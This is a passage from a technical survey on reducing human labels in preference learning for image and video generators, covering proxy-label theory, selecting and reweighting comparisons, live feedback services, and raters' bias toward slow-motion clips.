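DeDPO assumes almost nothing about the proxy, so a small set of human labels still limits what it can learn. Reducing the number of human labels further requires assumptions about how the proxy goes wrong. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza et al., 2024) describes four conditions under which proxy labels provably help. It compares the "true" generator, which would result from unlimited labels of the right kind, with the "proxy" generator, which would result from unlimited proxy labels.

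1. **The same distinctions between prompts.** If the true generator responds to two prompts in the same way, so does the proxy generator, and vice versa.
2. **A sufficient range of responses.** Every distribution of outputs that the true generator produces for some prompt is one that the proxy generator produces for some prompt, though not necessarily the same one.
3. **A compact description.** A small number of values, $D$, is enough to describe any of these distributions.
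4. **Smooth differences.** If the proxy generator responds to two prompts in similar ways, the true generator's responses to them are not very different.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an experienced doctor and a student doctor. Both recognise that two patients with morning headaches have the same problem. The student attributes it to stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test. The student would order a blood test for other patients, but has matched the wrong treatment to this group. A small number of the experienced doctor's decisions can correct the match. Labels from people with no medical training would probably violate the conditions, because they may not group the patients correctly or know the right treatments.

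Under these conditions, developers can train the model in two stages. They first use a large set of proxy labels to train it to turn each prompt into a compact description and that description into outputs. They then freeze both parts and use the scarce true labels to train a small adapter between them, which changes one description into another. In the medical example, the adapter learns to replace the student's treatment for each group of patients with the experienced doctor's.

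The adapter learns a function of only $D$ values. Without proxy labels, the model would have to learn a function of the prompt's full representation, which has $D'$ values, usually far more than $D$. The number of labels required by the paper's guarantees grows roughly as $(1/\epsilon)^D$ with the proxy and $(1/\epsilon)^{D'}$ without it, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error.

These numbers of labels are sufficient, but fewer might also work, so comparing them suggests an advantage for the proxy but doesn't prove that learning without it needs more labels. They are also much too large for planning. With $D = 3$, an error of 0.1 and every unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives more than a trillion labels. The guarantee also assumes that the first stage has learned its parts perfectly. The 2024 paper contains no experiments.

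For a video generator, some common proxy errors violate these conditions. A judge that ignores words about speed violates the first condition because it would treat "a dog walks slowly" and "a dog walks quickly" as the same prompt. The adapter would receive the same description for both and couldn't give them different clips. A judge that favours stillness for every prompt violates the second condition because the proxy generator would never produce clips with as much movement as people want. An additive reward correction could fix this error with a single term for movement, but the adapter could only choose among the proxy generator's overly still clips.

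The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A proxy that violates them can still reduce the number of human labels needed if its choices correlate with people's, as the weighted estimate shows. Developers can use the conditions when deciding where to get proxy labels. Annotators or judges that notice the right differences between prompts but sometimes choose the wrong output suit this method better than ones that miss those differences.

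## Choosing comparisons and collecting them during training

A team that can collect only 200 human labels has to decide which pairs to show people and when. The statistical corrections in the previous section are simplest with a random sample. But the proxy reward model already ranks most random pairs correctly, so labeling them reveals few of its errors. Labels collected before training may also cover outputs that the generator no longer produces.

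### Which pairs to ask about

Random sampling gives every pair the same chance of a human label, so the labelled pairs represent the whole pool, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If 1% of pairs show a particular fault, 200 random labels will cover about two of those pairs on average, with a 13% chance of covering none.

Uncertainty-based sampling collects labels for the comparisons where the reward model's predictions are least certain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained three reward models, each on a different resample of the same labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

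Suppose the three models give clip A a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of beating clip B. A human label would help show which model is right. If all three give A a 50% chance, they may have learned that people are split, and the rule skips the pair. The rule also skips the pair if all three give A a 95% chance, even if they are all wrong. For example, models that have learned the same preference for stillness will all confidently pick the frozen clip, so the rule will never send that pair to a person. In tests with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks.

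A team can also draw pairs from the current generator's outputs, which the reward model will have to score next. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, a language model now several generations old. Llama wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. GPT, standing in for a human expert, scored between 400 and 4,800 of the responses, and a second model learned to imitate its scores. The second model then scored the rest, and Llama was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

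Chen and colleagues compared random selection with coreset selection, which spreads the labels out so that every example in the pool is close to a labelled one. The table shows the change in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| GPT labels | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, coreset | MMLU, random | MMLU, coreset |
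|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +1.20 | +1.54 |

The AlpacaEval gain shrank after 1,200 or 1,700 labels, even though the evaluator kept getting more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak evaluator's noise protects against overoptimisation. Chance is a simpler explanation, because results on this benchmark had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points across training runs. This variation also makes it hard to tell from the table whether coreset selection beats random selection.

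With about 1,700 labels, training an evaluator and using it to label the other responses improved the language model by more than a point on both benchmarks, while using the same labels directly for DPO improved it by less than 0.1. Labels on the model's own responses, which varied more in quality, were also more useful than labels on existing human-written ones. Nearly all of the human-written responses were good, so balancing the scores left only 200 of 3,000 scored examples. The experiment tests how to build a proxy reward from few labels, but it doesn't test human correction or live labels because it involved one round of collection and no people.

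### Reweighting targeted labels

Targeted sampling finds more errors, but it distorts estimates of how common they are. Suppose a model judge has labelled 9,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones, and people disagree with it on 10% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones. If a team asks people about 100 pairs of each kind, it will find about 10 disagreements among the easy pairs and 40 among the hard ones, an apparent error rate of 25%. The actual rate across all 10,000 pairs is 13%.

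The true rate is $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 13\%$. The raw figure is too high because hard pairs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the pool. To correct it, the team divides each disagreement by the probability that it would have chosen that pair:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \frac{d_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs in the pool, $d_i$ is 1 if the person and the judge disagree on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the pair's chance of selection. Each labelled easy pair stands for 90 pairs and each labelled hard pair for 10, so the estimate is $(10 \times 90 + 40 \times 10)/10{,}000 = 13\%$.

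Reweighting removes the bias of an unbalanced sample, but the estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 2.7 points compared with 2.4 for 200 random labels. The most precise split would be about 169 easy pairs and 31 hard ones, with a standard error of 2.3. However, 200 random labels would include only about eight errors on hard pairs, while the targeted sample included 40. The targeted sample is therefore better for finding examples to learn from but worse for measuring the judge, so a team that needs both should set aside some of its labels for random pairs.

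The formula works only if every pair had some chance of selection. If the team labels only hard pairs, no weight can recover the error rate on easy pairs. The team also has to record the selection probabilities as it selects pairs, which is easy to forget when the selection rule depends on a reward model that keeps changing.

The same weights would correct the Debiased DPO loss, with $1/\pi_i$ replacing $M/n$, but they would make an already unstable loss less stable. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.3 and a person picks A, the training target is about 35 with a random sample of 200 pairs, and would be about 63 for an easy pair in the targeted sample.

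A learned correction $g$ does not always need weights. Choosing to show people a pair doesn't change which clip they prefer, so a correction flexible enough to represent their preferences exactly would learn the right answers even from a targeted sample. But a correction learned from 200 labels has to be much simpler. It will fit best on the kind of pair most common in its data, and if the data contains only hard pairs, it may worsen scores that were already right.

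### Letting human labels guide model labels

Human labels can also show where a reward model is weak, so that a model judge can collect more labels there. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this approach to train reward models for text. They started from about 40 million existing preference pairs of uneven quality. In the first stage, which covered roughly a million pairs, they repeated the following steps eight times:

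1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models.
2. Test it on pairs that people have checked.
3. For each checked pair, search the unchecked pool for pairs with similar prompts and similar criteria for a good answer.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions.

The number of new pairs depends on how badly the reward model did on a checked pair. If it gets the pair wrong, the search returns eight similar pairs. If it gets the pair right with probability $p$, the search returns $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Because this rule compares the reward model with people instead of with other models, it can find confident errors that an ensemble's disagreement would miss, but only errors like those in the checked set.

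The second stage used no new human labels. The best reward model from the first stage filtered the remaining pairs, and language models relabelled many of the pairs where it disagreed with the existing label. This left about 26 million pairs. Adding rejected pairs back with the winner and loser swapped raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

Liu and colleagues measured how much human checking contributed in the first round. Adding pairs filtered by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3. Including similar human-checked examples in the language models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain model labelling.

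How people worked mattered at least as much as whether they were involved. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Written criteria for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines and language-model assistants increased it to 3.2. A quick human choice was therefore only slightly better than a model's. The fuller protocol may help less with images, where people can often see the flaw, than with text that needs fact-checking. The experiment used only stored text, so it supports correcting proxy labels with fewer human ones but did not test live collection.

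### Asking for reasons

When a person chooses between two clips, the reward model gets the choice but not the reason for it. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a small share of the labels come with reasons. Their training set had 60,000 pairs of text responses, all with preference labels, and 12,000 of the pairs (a fifth) also had a written human critique.

They trained generative reward models, which write a critique of the two responses before choosing one. Such a model can pick the right response for bad reasons, since guessing works half the time. To check the reasons, Li and colleagues trained a helper model on the human critiques. For each pair, it lists the key points that a good critique should cover, then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the critique's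 score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores $6/9 = 0.67$. If it missed both of those points instead, it would score 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The reward model receives a reward of $1 + \lambda q$ if it picks the right response and zero otherwise, where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. The helper model then applies what it has learned to the 48,000 pairs without critiques and keeps learning from their preference labels during training.

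A 12-billion-parameter base model averaged 67.4 on seven benchmarks when trained on preference labels alone and 70.3 when critiques were added. Almost all of the improvement came from the pairs that had no critique. When Li and colleagues used the helper model only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, the average was again 67.4. They also kept all the preference labels and increased the number of critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy rose with each increase.

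The new reward models also gave better results when used to train a language model. A small model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 84.8 to 83.7 when trained on a reward learned from preference labels alone, but rose to 87.1 with the new reward.

However, some of the improvement may come from the knowledge of Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger language model that turned the human critiques into lists of key points and marked the examples that trained the helper model. The coverage test doesn't separate Qwen's contribution from that of the critiques, because fewer critiques also meant less input from Qwen. The experiment used stored text, and its human critiques explain preference labels instead of correcting wrong ones. A video team could ask some annotators for a short reason, such as "her hand passes through the cup", and use it to decide which clips to examine next.

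### Collecting labels while the generator trains

All of these methods can choose among stored pairs. To keep up with a changing generator, a team has to repeat the collection during the run:

1. Generate several outputs for each of a set of prompts with the current generator.
2. Show people pairs of these outputs, in random order.
3. Combine the votes into a preference for each pair or a ranking of each group.
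4. Use the result to update the reward model or the generator.
5. Discard labels that have become too old for their purpose, and start again.

Christiano and colleagues used a loop like this in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari game players. The learner acted, people compared clips and the reward model trained in parallel, so the learner never waited for people. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and usually answered within three to five seconds. They could also call a pair equal or skip it.

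With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari players used 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. In Q\*bert, where short clips are hard to judge, the player trained on human labels never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true score because people rewarded the player for approaching other cars. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

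Their most relevant experiment for live collection used simulated labels instead of human ones. It kept the number of labels fixed but gathered them all at the start of training, and performance was poor. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on without end. The experiment exaggerates the benefit of live collection for media generators, because its early clips came from an untrained player moving almost at random. A pretrained video generator's first clips have far more in common with its later ones.

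Christiano and colleagues collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so each doubling of the run's length got about the same number of labels. On this schedule, a team with 200 labels and a 1,000-step run would collect about 50 between steps 63 and 125, 50 more by step 250, 50 more by step 500, and the last 50 by step 1,000. The schedule suits a learner that starts with no reward. A team that already has a proxy reward may need its labels later, once the generator has trained long enough to exploit the proxy's errors. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator against HPS, the generator's metrics began to collapse only after step 1,200.

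### Live feedback for an image generator

*HERO* used live human judgements to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. A person marks the good images in a batch and picks the best one. A small network then learns to place the good images close to the best one and the bad images far from it. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image in this learned space. This reward gives more information than a label of good or bad. On one task, replacing the similarity with a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones lowered the success rate from 91% to 78%.

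The method also starts the next batch from random noise close to the noise that produced good images, so the batch contains more images that the person is likely to approve of.

The hardest task was drawing a normal human hand. One person judged 1,152 images, 128 in each of nine rounds, and the share of normal hands rose from 11.9% to 34.2%. D3PO, an earlier method that trains on live human feedback with a version of DPO, reached 33.3% with about 5,000 judgements. That figure comes from the D3PO paper, so different people decided what counted as a normal hand.

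Four other tasks used 512 judgements each. The table gives the share of images that met the task's conditions.

| Task | Before training | Prompt improved by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | *HERO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 100% |

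DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few reference images, here the four that the person liked best. On the mountain task, rewriting the prompt worked almost as well as using 512 judgements. The other three tasks gained more from live feedback, but the three people who judged the final images had also trained the models. Another viewer might disagree with them, because they knew what they had asked for.

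Each model was trained for a single prompt, whereas a general-purpose generator has to handle many thousands. Collecting 512 judgements for each of 1,000 prompts would require 512,000 judgements. Training on one prompt to avoid nudity also raised the share of safe images on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. The experiment shows that a few hundred live judgements can change a generator's behaviour on a narrow task, but it did not test sparse labelling, because people judged every training image.

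### Auditing, refreshing and replacing the reward model

A team can use live labels to audit a reward model, refresh it or replace it, and these uses need very different numbers of labels.

An audit measures the reward model without changing it. At intervals, the team shows people random pairs of the current generator's outputs, asks which they prefer, and checks how often the reward model agrees. With 50 labels, a measured agreement of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points. If true agreement fell from 80% to 60% between two such audits, the difference would be statistically significant only about six times in ten. Small audits can catch a collapse but will often miss a gradual decline. Comparing current outputs with those from an earlier checkpoint is a useful second check because it can also reveal damage from the optimiser. If the team stops training or picks a checkpoint because of an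 audit, those labels have influenced the generator and can no longer serve as held-out human evaluation.

Refreshing means retraining the reward model, or a correction added to it, on new labels. Christiano and colleagues refreshed their reward model throughout training, as did Cao and colleagues with five volunteers. PBRR refreshes its reward model between rounds and pairs current outputs with reference ones to look for errors. A refreshed reward model can score any number of outputs that no person has seen, so a few labels can guide training on many outputs. Between refreshes, the generator can still exploit the reward model's errors.

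If human judgements replace the reward model, people must judge every output the generator trains on. *HERO* works this way, because its similarity scores apply only to images a person has just judged. This removes the learned reward model's errors but makes each training step depend on new human judgements.

Rapidata sells a live labelling service called Flows, which its *Continuous human feedback for RLHF* describes as a way to refresh or replace a reward model. A developer writes a question, such as which of two images looks better, and sends batches of outputs during training. Each batch has a minimum and maximum number of responses and a time limit, after which the service returns whatever votes have arrived. The results include a matrix of how often each output beat each of the others. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the voters are users of apps such as Duolingo and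 Candy Crush who choose to answer a question instead of watching an advert. Rapidata's founder told the site that a few clients already use the service inside the training loop.

### Whether people can vote fast enough

Rapidata claims to collect more than 6,000 votes a minute. In its example of a single training step, the generator makes eight images for one prompt and people cast up to 500 votes on them, which the company says takes 3 to 8 seconds. The two claims are consistent, since 500 votes at 6,000 a minute take 5 seconds.

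But a training step usually covers many prompts. If it covers 64, an ordinary number, each step needs 32,000 votes, which take 5 minutes and 20 seconds to collect. A run of 1,000 steps needs 32 million votes and takes about 89 hours, not counting the time to generate the images or update the model. If each vote takes 3 to 5 seconds, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, people would spend a total of 27,000 to 44,000 hours voting.

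The company's own example, which shows 323 groups of images open at once and 6,320 votes a minute, suggests the same problem. If the votes were shared equally, each group would get about 20 a minute, so collecting 500 would take over 25 minutes. With the five-minute time limit in the sample code, each group would get about 98.

VentureBeat also reports a higher capacity of 1.5 million votes an hour. At that rate, the 64-prompt run would take about 21 hours. For video, a person needs at least 10 seconds to watch two five-second clips one after the other, and adding voters doesn't shorten that time.

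The other uses of live labels need far fewer votes. Another Rapidata example sends one batch every 100 steps and collects 600 responses per batch.

| Use in a 1,000-step run | Votes | Time at 6,000 votes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: 50 pairs at four points, one vote each | 200 | 2 seconds |
| Refresh: 600 votes every 100 steps | 6,000 | 1 minute |
| Replace: 500 votes for each of 64 prompts at every step | 32 million | 89 hours |

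A team could replace the reward model in less time by collecting fewer votes per prompt. With 500 votes, each of the eight images appears in 125 comparisons, and its win rate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 50 votes, the standard error rises to about 14 points, but the run takes 9 hours instead of 89. Random noise partly averages out over many prompts and steps, so 50 votes may be the better choice.

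All of these speeds are the company's own claims. VentureBeat's report relies on a press release and an interview with the founder, so it is not an independent test. A convincing test would time the service with dozens of prompts at once. It would also compare the resulting generator with one trained on the same number of stored labels, as judged by people who had no part in the training.

### Late votes and missing votes

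Training can pause until votes arrive or continue without them. If a step takes 30 seconds and votes take five minutes, a generator that continues training will be ten steps ahead of its labels when they arrive. How much this lag matters depends on what the labels are used for.

A late label still correctly describes the two clips the person saw, so it remains valid training data for a reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept using old comparisons, although for the Atari games they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000. Old labels are no use for an audit because they describe an earlier generator. They have limited use for updating the generator directly. Methods like the one in *HERO* can reweight an old output by how likely the current generator is to produce it, but the weights quickly become extreme. If the current generator is 5% less likely than the old one to take each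 of 50 denoising steps, it is only about 8% as likely to follow the same path from noise to image. Discarding old outputs after a few updates is usually simpler.

A time limit keeps training moving, but the votes that arrive in time may not represent all voters. Pairs that are hard to judge take longer, so they tend to get fewer votes, and the people who answer first may be less careful or live in particular time zones. Small vote counts are especially harmful when training normalises rewards within a group. Suppose four clips are equally good and each takes part in ten comparisons. By chance, they might win 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% of them. After normalisation the rewards are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, as large as they would be if the clips really differed a lot in quality.

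One way to limit this is to combine the votes with the proxy's prediction. If $w$ of $n$ voters chose clip A and the proxy gives A a probability $p$ of winning, the estimate is

$$\frac{w + kp}{n + k},$$

where $k$ is the number of votes that the proxy's prediction is worth. Suppose $p = 0.4$ and $k = 20$. If 6 of 8 voters choose A, the estimate is 50%, so the clips count as equal. If 150 of 200 choose A, the estimate is 72%, and the proxy hardly matters. The team can choose $k$ from past pairs, by checking how well the proxy predicted the final votes.

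### Recent labels and dishonest votes

A reward model that trains only on its latest labels can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Suppose 50 labels teach it to penalise frozen clips, and the generator starts to make shaky ones instead. If the next 50 labels are all about shakiness and the team trains on those alone, the penalty for frozen clips may fade and the generator can go back to making them. PBRR avoids this by refitting its correction in every round to all the labels collected so far.

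Small batches also make it easy for a reward model to memorise individual examples. To check for this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the labels from each reward model. They adjusted the strength of regularisation, which discourages large weights, to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In *HERO*, the risk is relying on a single favourite image. When every new image started near the best one's noise, training was less stable at first and the final success rate on the cat task was 71%. The rate was 75% when half of the images started near the best one's noise and half near the noise of all the good ones.

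Careless votes act like random label errors and mostly weaken the signal. Dishonest votes can be worse because they can all skew the labels in the same direction. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Illusion* that a small amount of malicious preference data can corrupt the training of text-to-image generators. Live collection leaves less time to notice such data before the generator learns from it.

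VentureBeat reports that Rapidata keeps a record of each respondent's reliability over time. A team can also limit how many votes one account contributes and mix in questions with known answers. Saving checkpoints along with the labels that influenced them lets the team undo an update if it later finds a problem. Dishonest voters in the crowd cannot influence an audit by a small group of trusted annotators recruited separately.

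## What human preference labels measure

Every correction so far moves a proxy closer to human labels, which assumes those labels are the right target. Suppose a user asks a video generator for "a police car chasing a motorbike through a market at full speed". In one clip, the vehicles move slowly and everything looks right. In the other, the chase is fast, but the motorbike's front wheel bends and a bystander's arm melts. A viewer compares the two and picks the slow clip. The label records a genuine human preference, but training on it would teach the generator to make slow chases.

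### Choice, judgement, expectation and engagement

A quick preference label records which of two clips a viewer liked better after watching each once. Viewers easily notice a melting arm, but to notice that a chase is too slow, they have to remember what the prompt asked for. If the team asks only which clip looks better, viewers have no reason to think about speed.

For a considered judgement, the viewer reads the prompt, replays both clips and answers separate questions. The same person might now say that the fast clip follows the prompt better and that the slow one has fewer faults. Both can be true, but a single choice between the clips would have hidden one of these answers. Extra care can also make labels more useful, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues found when they gave written criteria to people labelling text.

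Other viewers can only guess what the user who wrote the prompt expected. Someone cutting an action trailer may not mind a bent wheel on screen for half a second, but someone making a road-safety film might reject both clips.

Engagement is what viewers do, such as watching to the end, replaying or clicking. People might replay the faster clip because the melting arm is funny, so engagement could favour it for a reason unrelated to the chase. Some advertisers would accept that, but for most other purposes engagement is a proxy.

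### Raters' preference for slow motion

Video generators make slow clips without visible flaws more reliably than fast ones. When a team generates two clips for a prompt from independent noise, one may be nearly still, while the other may move as requested but contain distorted limbs. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters often pick the nearly still clip, and that a generator trained on their choices produces clips with less motion.

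Researchers generated two five-second video clips for each of 30,000 prompts. Two annotators labelled each pair, and a reviewer corrected mistakes. The annotators considered how well each clip matched the text, how good it looked and how consistent it was over time, and they could call a tie. Nobody asked them to judge how much the clips moved, although checking a clip carefully against its prompt would sometimes have included that. After ordinary DPO on the roughly 10,000 pairs that had a winner, an automatic measure of movement fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on 419 prompts about human action, while the scores for visual quality and text matching rose.

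Wu and colleagues don't report how often raters chose the slower clip, so their main evidence is the drop in movement after training. DPO itself could have caused some of that drop. But when they used the same DPO loss on pairs with matching movement, the movement measure fell only to 80.0, which suggests that most of the drop came from the comparisons.

They also tested whether reward models show the same preference. They took 10,000 generated clips, made a frozen version of each by repeating a single frame for five seconds, and used two reward models to compare the versions. VisionReward ranked the frozen clip higher 68% to 71% of the time, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward, from Liu and colleagues' VideoAlign work, ranked it higher 18% to 20% of the time.

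Both models score several qualities and combine the scores. VideoReward takes a plain average, while VisionReward learns a weight for each quality from people's overall choices. In its training data, those choices were negatively correlated with object movement, so it learned to lower a clip's score for movement. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting separate labels for each quality, though they call their analysis preliminary. No people judged the frozen clips, so the test doesn't show how much more VisionReward favors stillness than human raters do.

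A reward model may pass this test by rejecting a completely frozen clip and still prefer a slow chase to a fast one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training on VideoAlign's preferences still reduced movement.

### Matching the motion and labelling each second

Wu and colleagues' solution is to make both clips in a pair move in the same way. They start from a real video $x$ that fits the prompt and mix in two different samples of noise, $\epsilon^0$ and $\epsilon^1$:

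$$x^0_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x^1_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1.$$

The generator then removes the noise from both. With $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, enough of the real video remains to determine the layout and movement, but the details differ. In the chase example, both clips would now show the same fast pursuit, so the viewer could object to the melting arm without also voting against speed.

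Matched pairs preserved most of the movement but gave worse image quality and text matching than ordinary pairs, partly because they are less varied. Another reason is that two matched clips share many parts that look fine, and DPO can make the generator worse at those parts. To check this, Wu and colleagues blurred the centre of 5,195 photographs and gave them to the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Its predictions became less accurate even in the untouched areas around the blur. In those areas, DPO's push away from the losing image would outweigh its pull towards the winning one.

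They therefore asked raters to compare the clips one second at a time. More than 60% of the pairs had at least one second in which each clip was better. The training loss adds up the seconds:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{f} l_f\, m_f\Big)\right],$$

where $l_f$ is 1 if clip A is better in second $f$, −1 if clip B is better and 0 for a tie, and $m_f$ is the reward margin that DPO computes for that second. Suppose clip A is better for three seconds, clip B is better in the fourth, where A's motorbike loses a wheel, and the fifth is a tie. One label for the whole clip would teach the generator to copy A's missing wheel as well. With separate labels, it learns from B in the fourth second and ignores the fifth.

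The table gives VisionReward's scores for separate qualities on 128 prompts with difficult movement.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Movement | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30,000 | 0.535 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.867 |
| Matched pairs | 30,000 | 0.652 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.843 |
| Matched pairs, labels per second (DenseDPO) | 10,000 | 0.680 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.863 |

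DenseDPO kept the original amount of movement and matched ordinary DPO on everything else. People who compared clips for the same prompts also found DenseDPO's much more dynamic and otherwise about as good. The advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues merged the per-second labels into one majority label per clip, so it came from the finer labels and not from more careful raters.

DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but this didn't save human effort. Labelling the 10,000 pairs second by second took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each, and it involved up to 50,000 separate judgements.

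Doubling the number of labelled pairs raised DenseDPO's visual quality score from 0.376 to 0.395, and halving it lowered the score to 0.305. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels lowered the score only to 0.368. This is surprising, because a set with that many random flips should be worth about as much as a correctly labelled set 36% of its size. Halving the labels also halved the number of videos, though, and the variety of videos may matter more than the number of correct labels. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered the score to 0.250, a larger drop than halving caused.

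Shorter comparisons also helped when GPT o3 was the judge. It agreed with people's choices 53% of the time when it judged whole clips, and 71% when it judged each second and the majority of those judgments decided the result. DenseDPO trained on GPT o3's labels for 55,000 pairs scored 0.368 for visual quality, close to the result with human labels. The main experiment used stored human labels with no proxy to correct, the GPT version used only proxy labels, and neither used live labels.

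### Why more labels can strengthen the error

Collecting more labels averages out raters' random mistakes but not a preference they share. Suppose people choose the slow clip in 65% of pairs where one clip is slow and clean and the other is fast and flawed. With 20 labels, the margin of error is 21 percentage points, so the reward model may not learn any preference about speed. With 2,000 labels, the margin is 2 points, and the reward model reliably learns an advantage of $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$ for slow clips.

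Training then amplifies this advantage. Under a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best generator multiplies the odds of making the slow clip instead of the fast one by $e^{0.62/0.1}$, or about 490, so a moderate majority among raters becomes a near-certainty in the generator's output. Wu and colleagues' experiments don't test this directly, because they varied only the number of per-second labels on matched pairs. Doubling those labels left movement almost unchanged, at 0.682.

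The same problem affects corrections. Suppose a model judge picks the fast clip in 60% of these pairs, while people pick it in 35%. Debiased DPO would remove the 25-point difference as judge bias. If the users who wrote the prompts wanted fast chases, the judge's original 60% was closer to what they wanted than the corrected 35%. Collecting labels live would not fix this, because raters who see the newest clips can still prefer the slow ones.

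A team has to change what it asks raters or which clips it compares, for example by asking about movement separately, showing the prompt beside the clips, or matching the movement within each pair. However, raters who only see pairs with matched movement can't show how much movement they want. DenseDPO takes that amount from the real videos.

### Rewarding motion directly

Another reply is to leave the comparisons alone and change how much each one counts. In the method of Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, a reward model trained on public human labels picks a winner and a loser for each prompt, and also scores the movement of objects and of the camera in each clip. With $\Delta_{\text{object}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{camera}}$ for the winner's movement scores minus the loser's, the weights in the DPO loss are

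$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{object}} + \Delta_{\text{camera}}\big), \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w.$$

The weight $w_w$ multiplies the pull towards the winner, and $w_l$ multiplies the push away from the loser. If both clips move equally, both weights are 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. If the differences add up to −2, as they might when the slow chase wins, the weights are 0.62 and 1.38.

The generator then learns less from the slow winner, as Yang and colleagues intend, but it also moves away from the fast loser more strongly, because the weights always sum to 2. If pushing away from a fast clip has the same effect on speed as moving towards a slow one, the total pressure to slow down stays the same. The method can only help if the pull towards winners affects movement more than the push away from losers.

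Movement recovered in the McSc experiments. The base generator, VideoCrafter2, scored 42.5 for movement. An earlier preference method, VideoDPO, lowered this to 32.6, while McSc reached 43.3. VideoDPO used a different reward model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. More direct evidence is that McSc scored only 40.6 when it adjusted for object movement alone and 38.7 for camera movement alone.

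McSc's weights contain no explicit term for the prompt's requirements, so they strengthen the pull towards winners that move more, both for the chase and for "a candle burning in a still room". Removing a bias would speed up the chase and leave the candle alone. Yang and colleagues state that they want to favour movement even if other qualities are slightly lower. This is the designers' preference, and it happens to match the prompt in the chase example.

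McSc's result is easier to defend than its formula. Its final movement score is close to the base generator's, so in practice the method mostly offsets the loss of movement caused by preference training. It also beat VideoDPO on following instructions in a human evaluation of 100 groups of clips. A fairer test would use separate prompts for fast and still scenes and have the people who wrote the prompts judge the clips.

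### When raters disagree

Viewers may disagree about the chase because they care about different things. Suppose the generator also makes a third clip, with moderate speed and small glitches. Of 100 viewers, 60 like the smooth clip best and the fast clip least, 40 have the opposite order, and everyone puts the third clip in the middle. A single reward score per clip ranks the smooth clip first, since it wins 60% of its comparisons. Training on that score would give 40 viewers the clip they like least, even though the third clip is nobody's last choice. The score is also the same whether the viewers split into two groups with firm preferences or are each slightly unsure.

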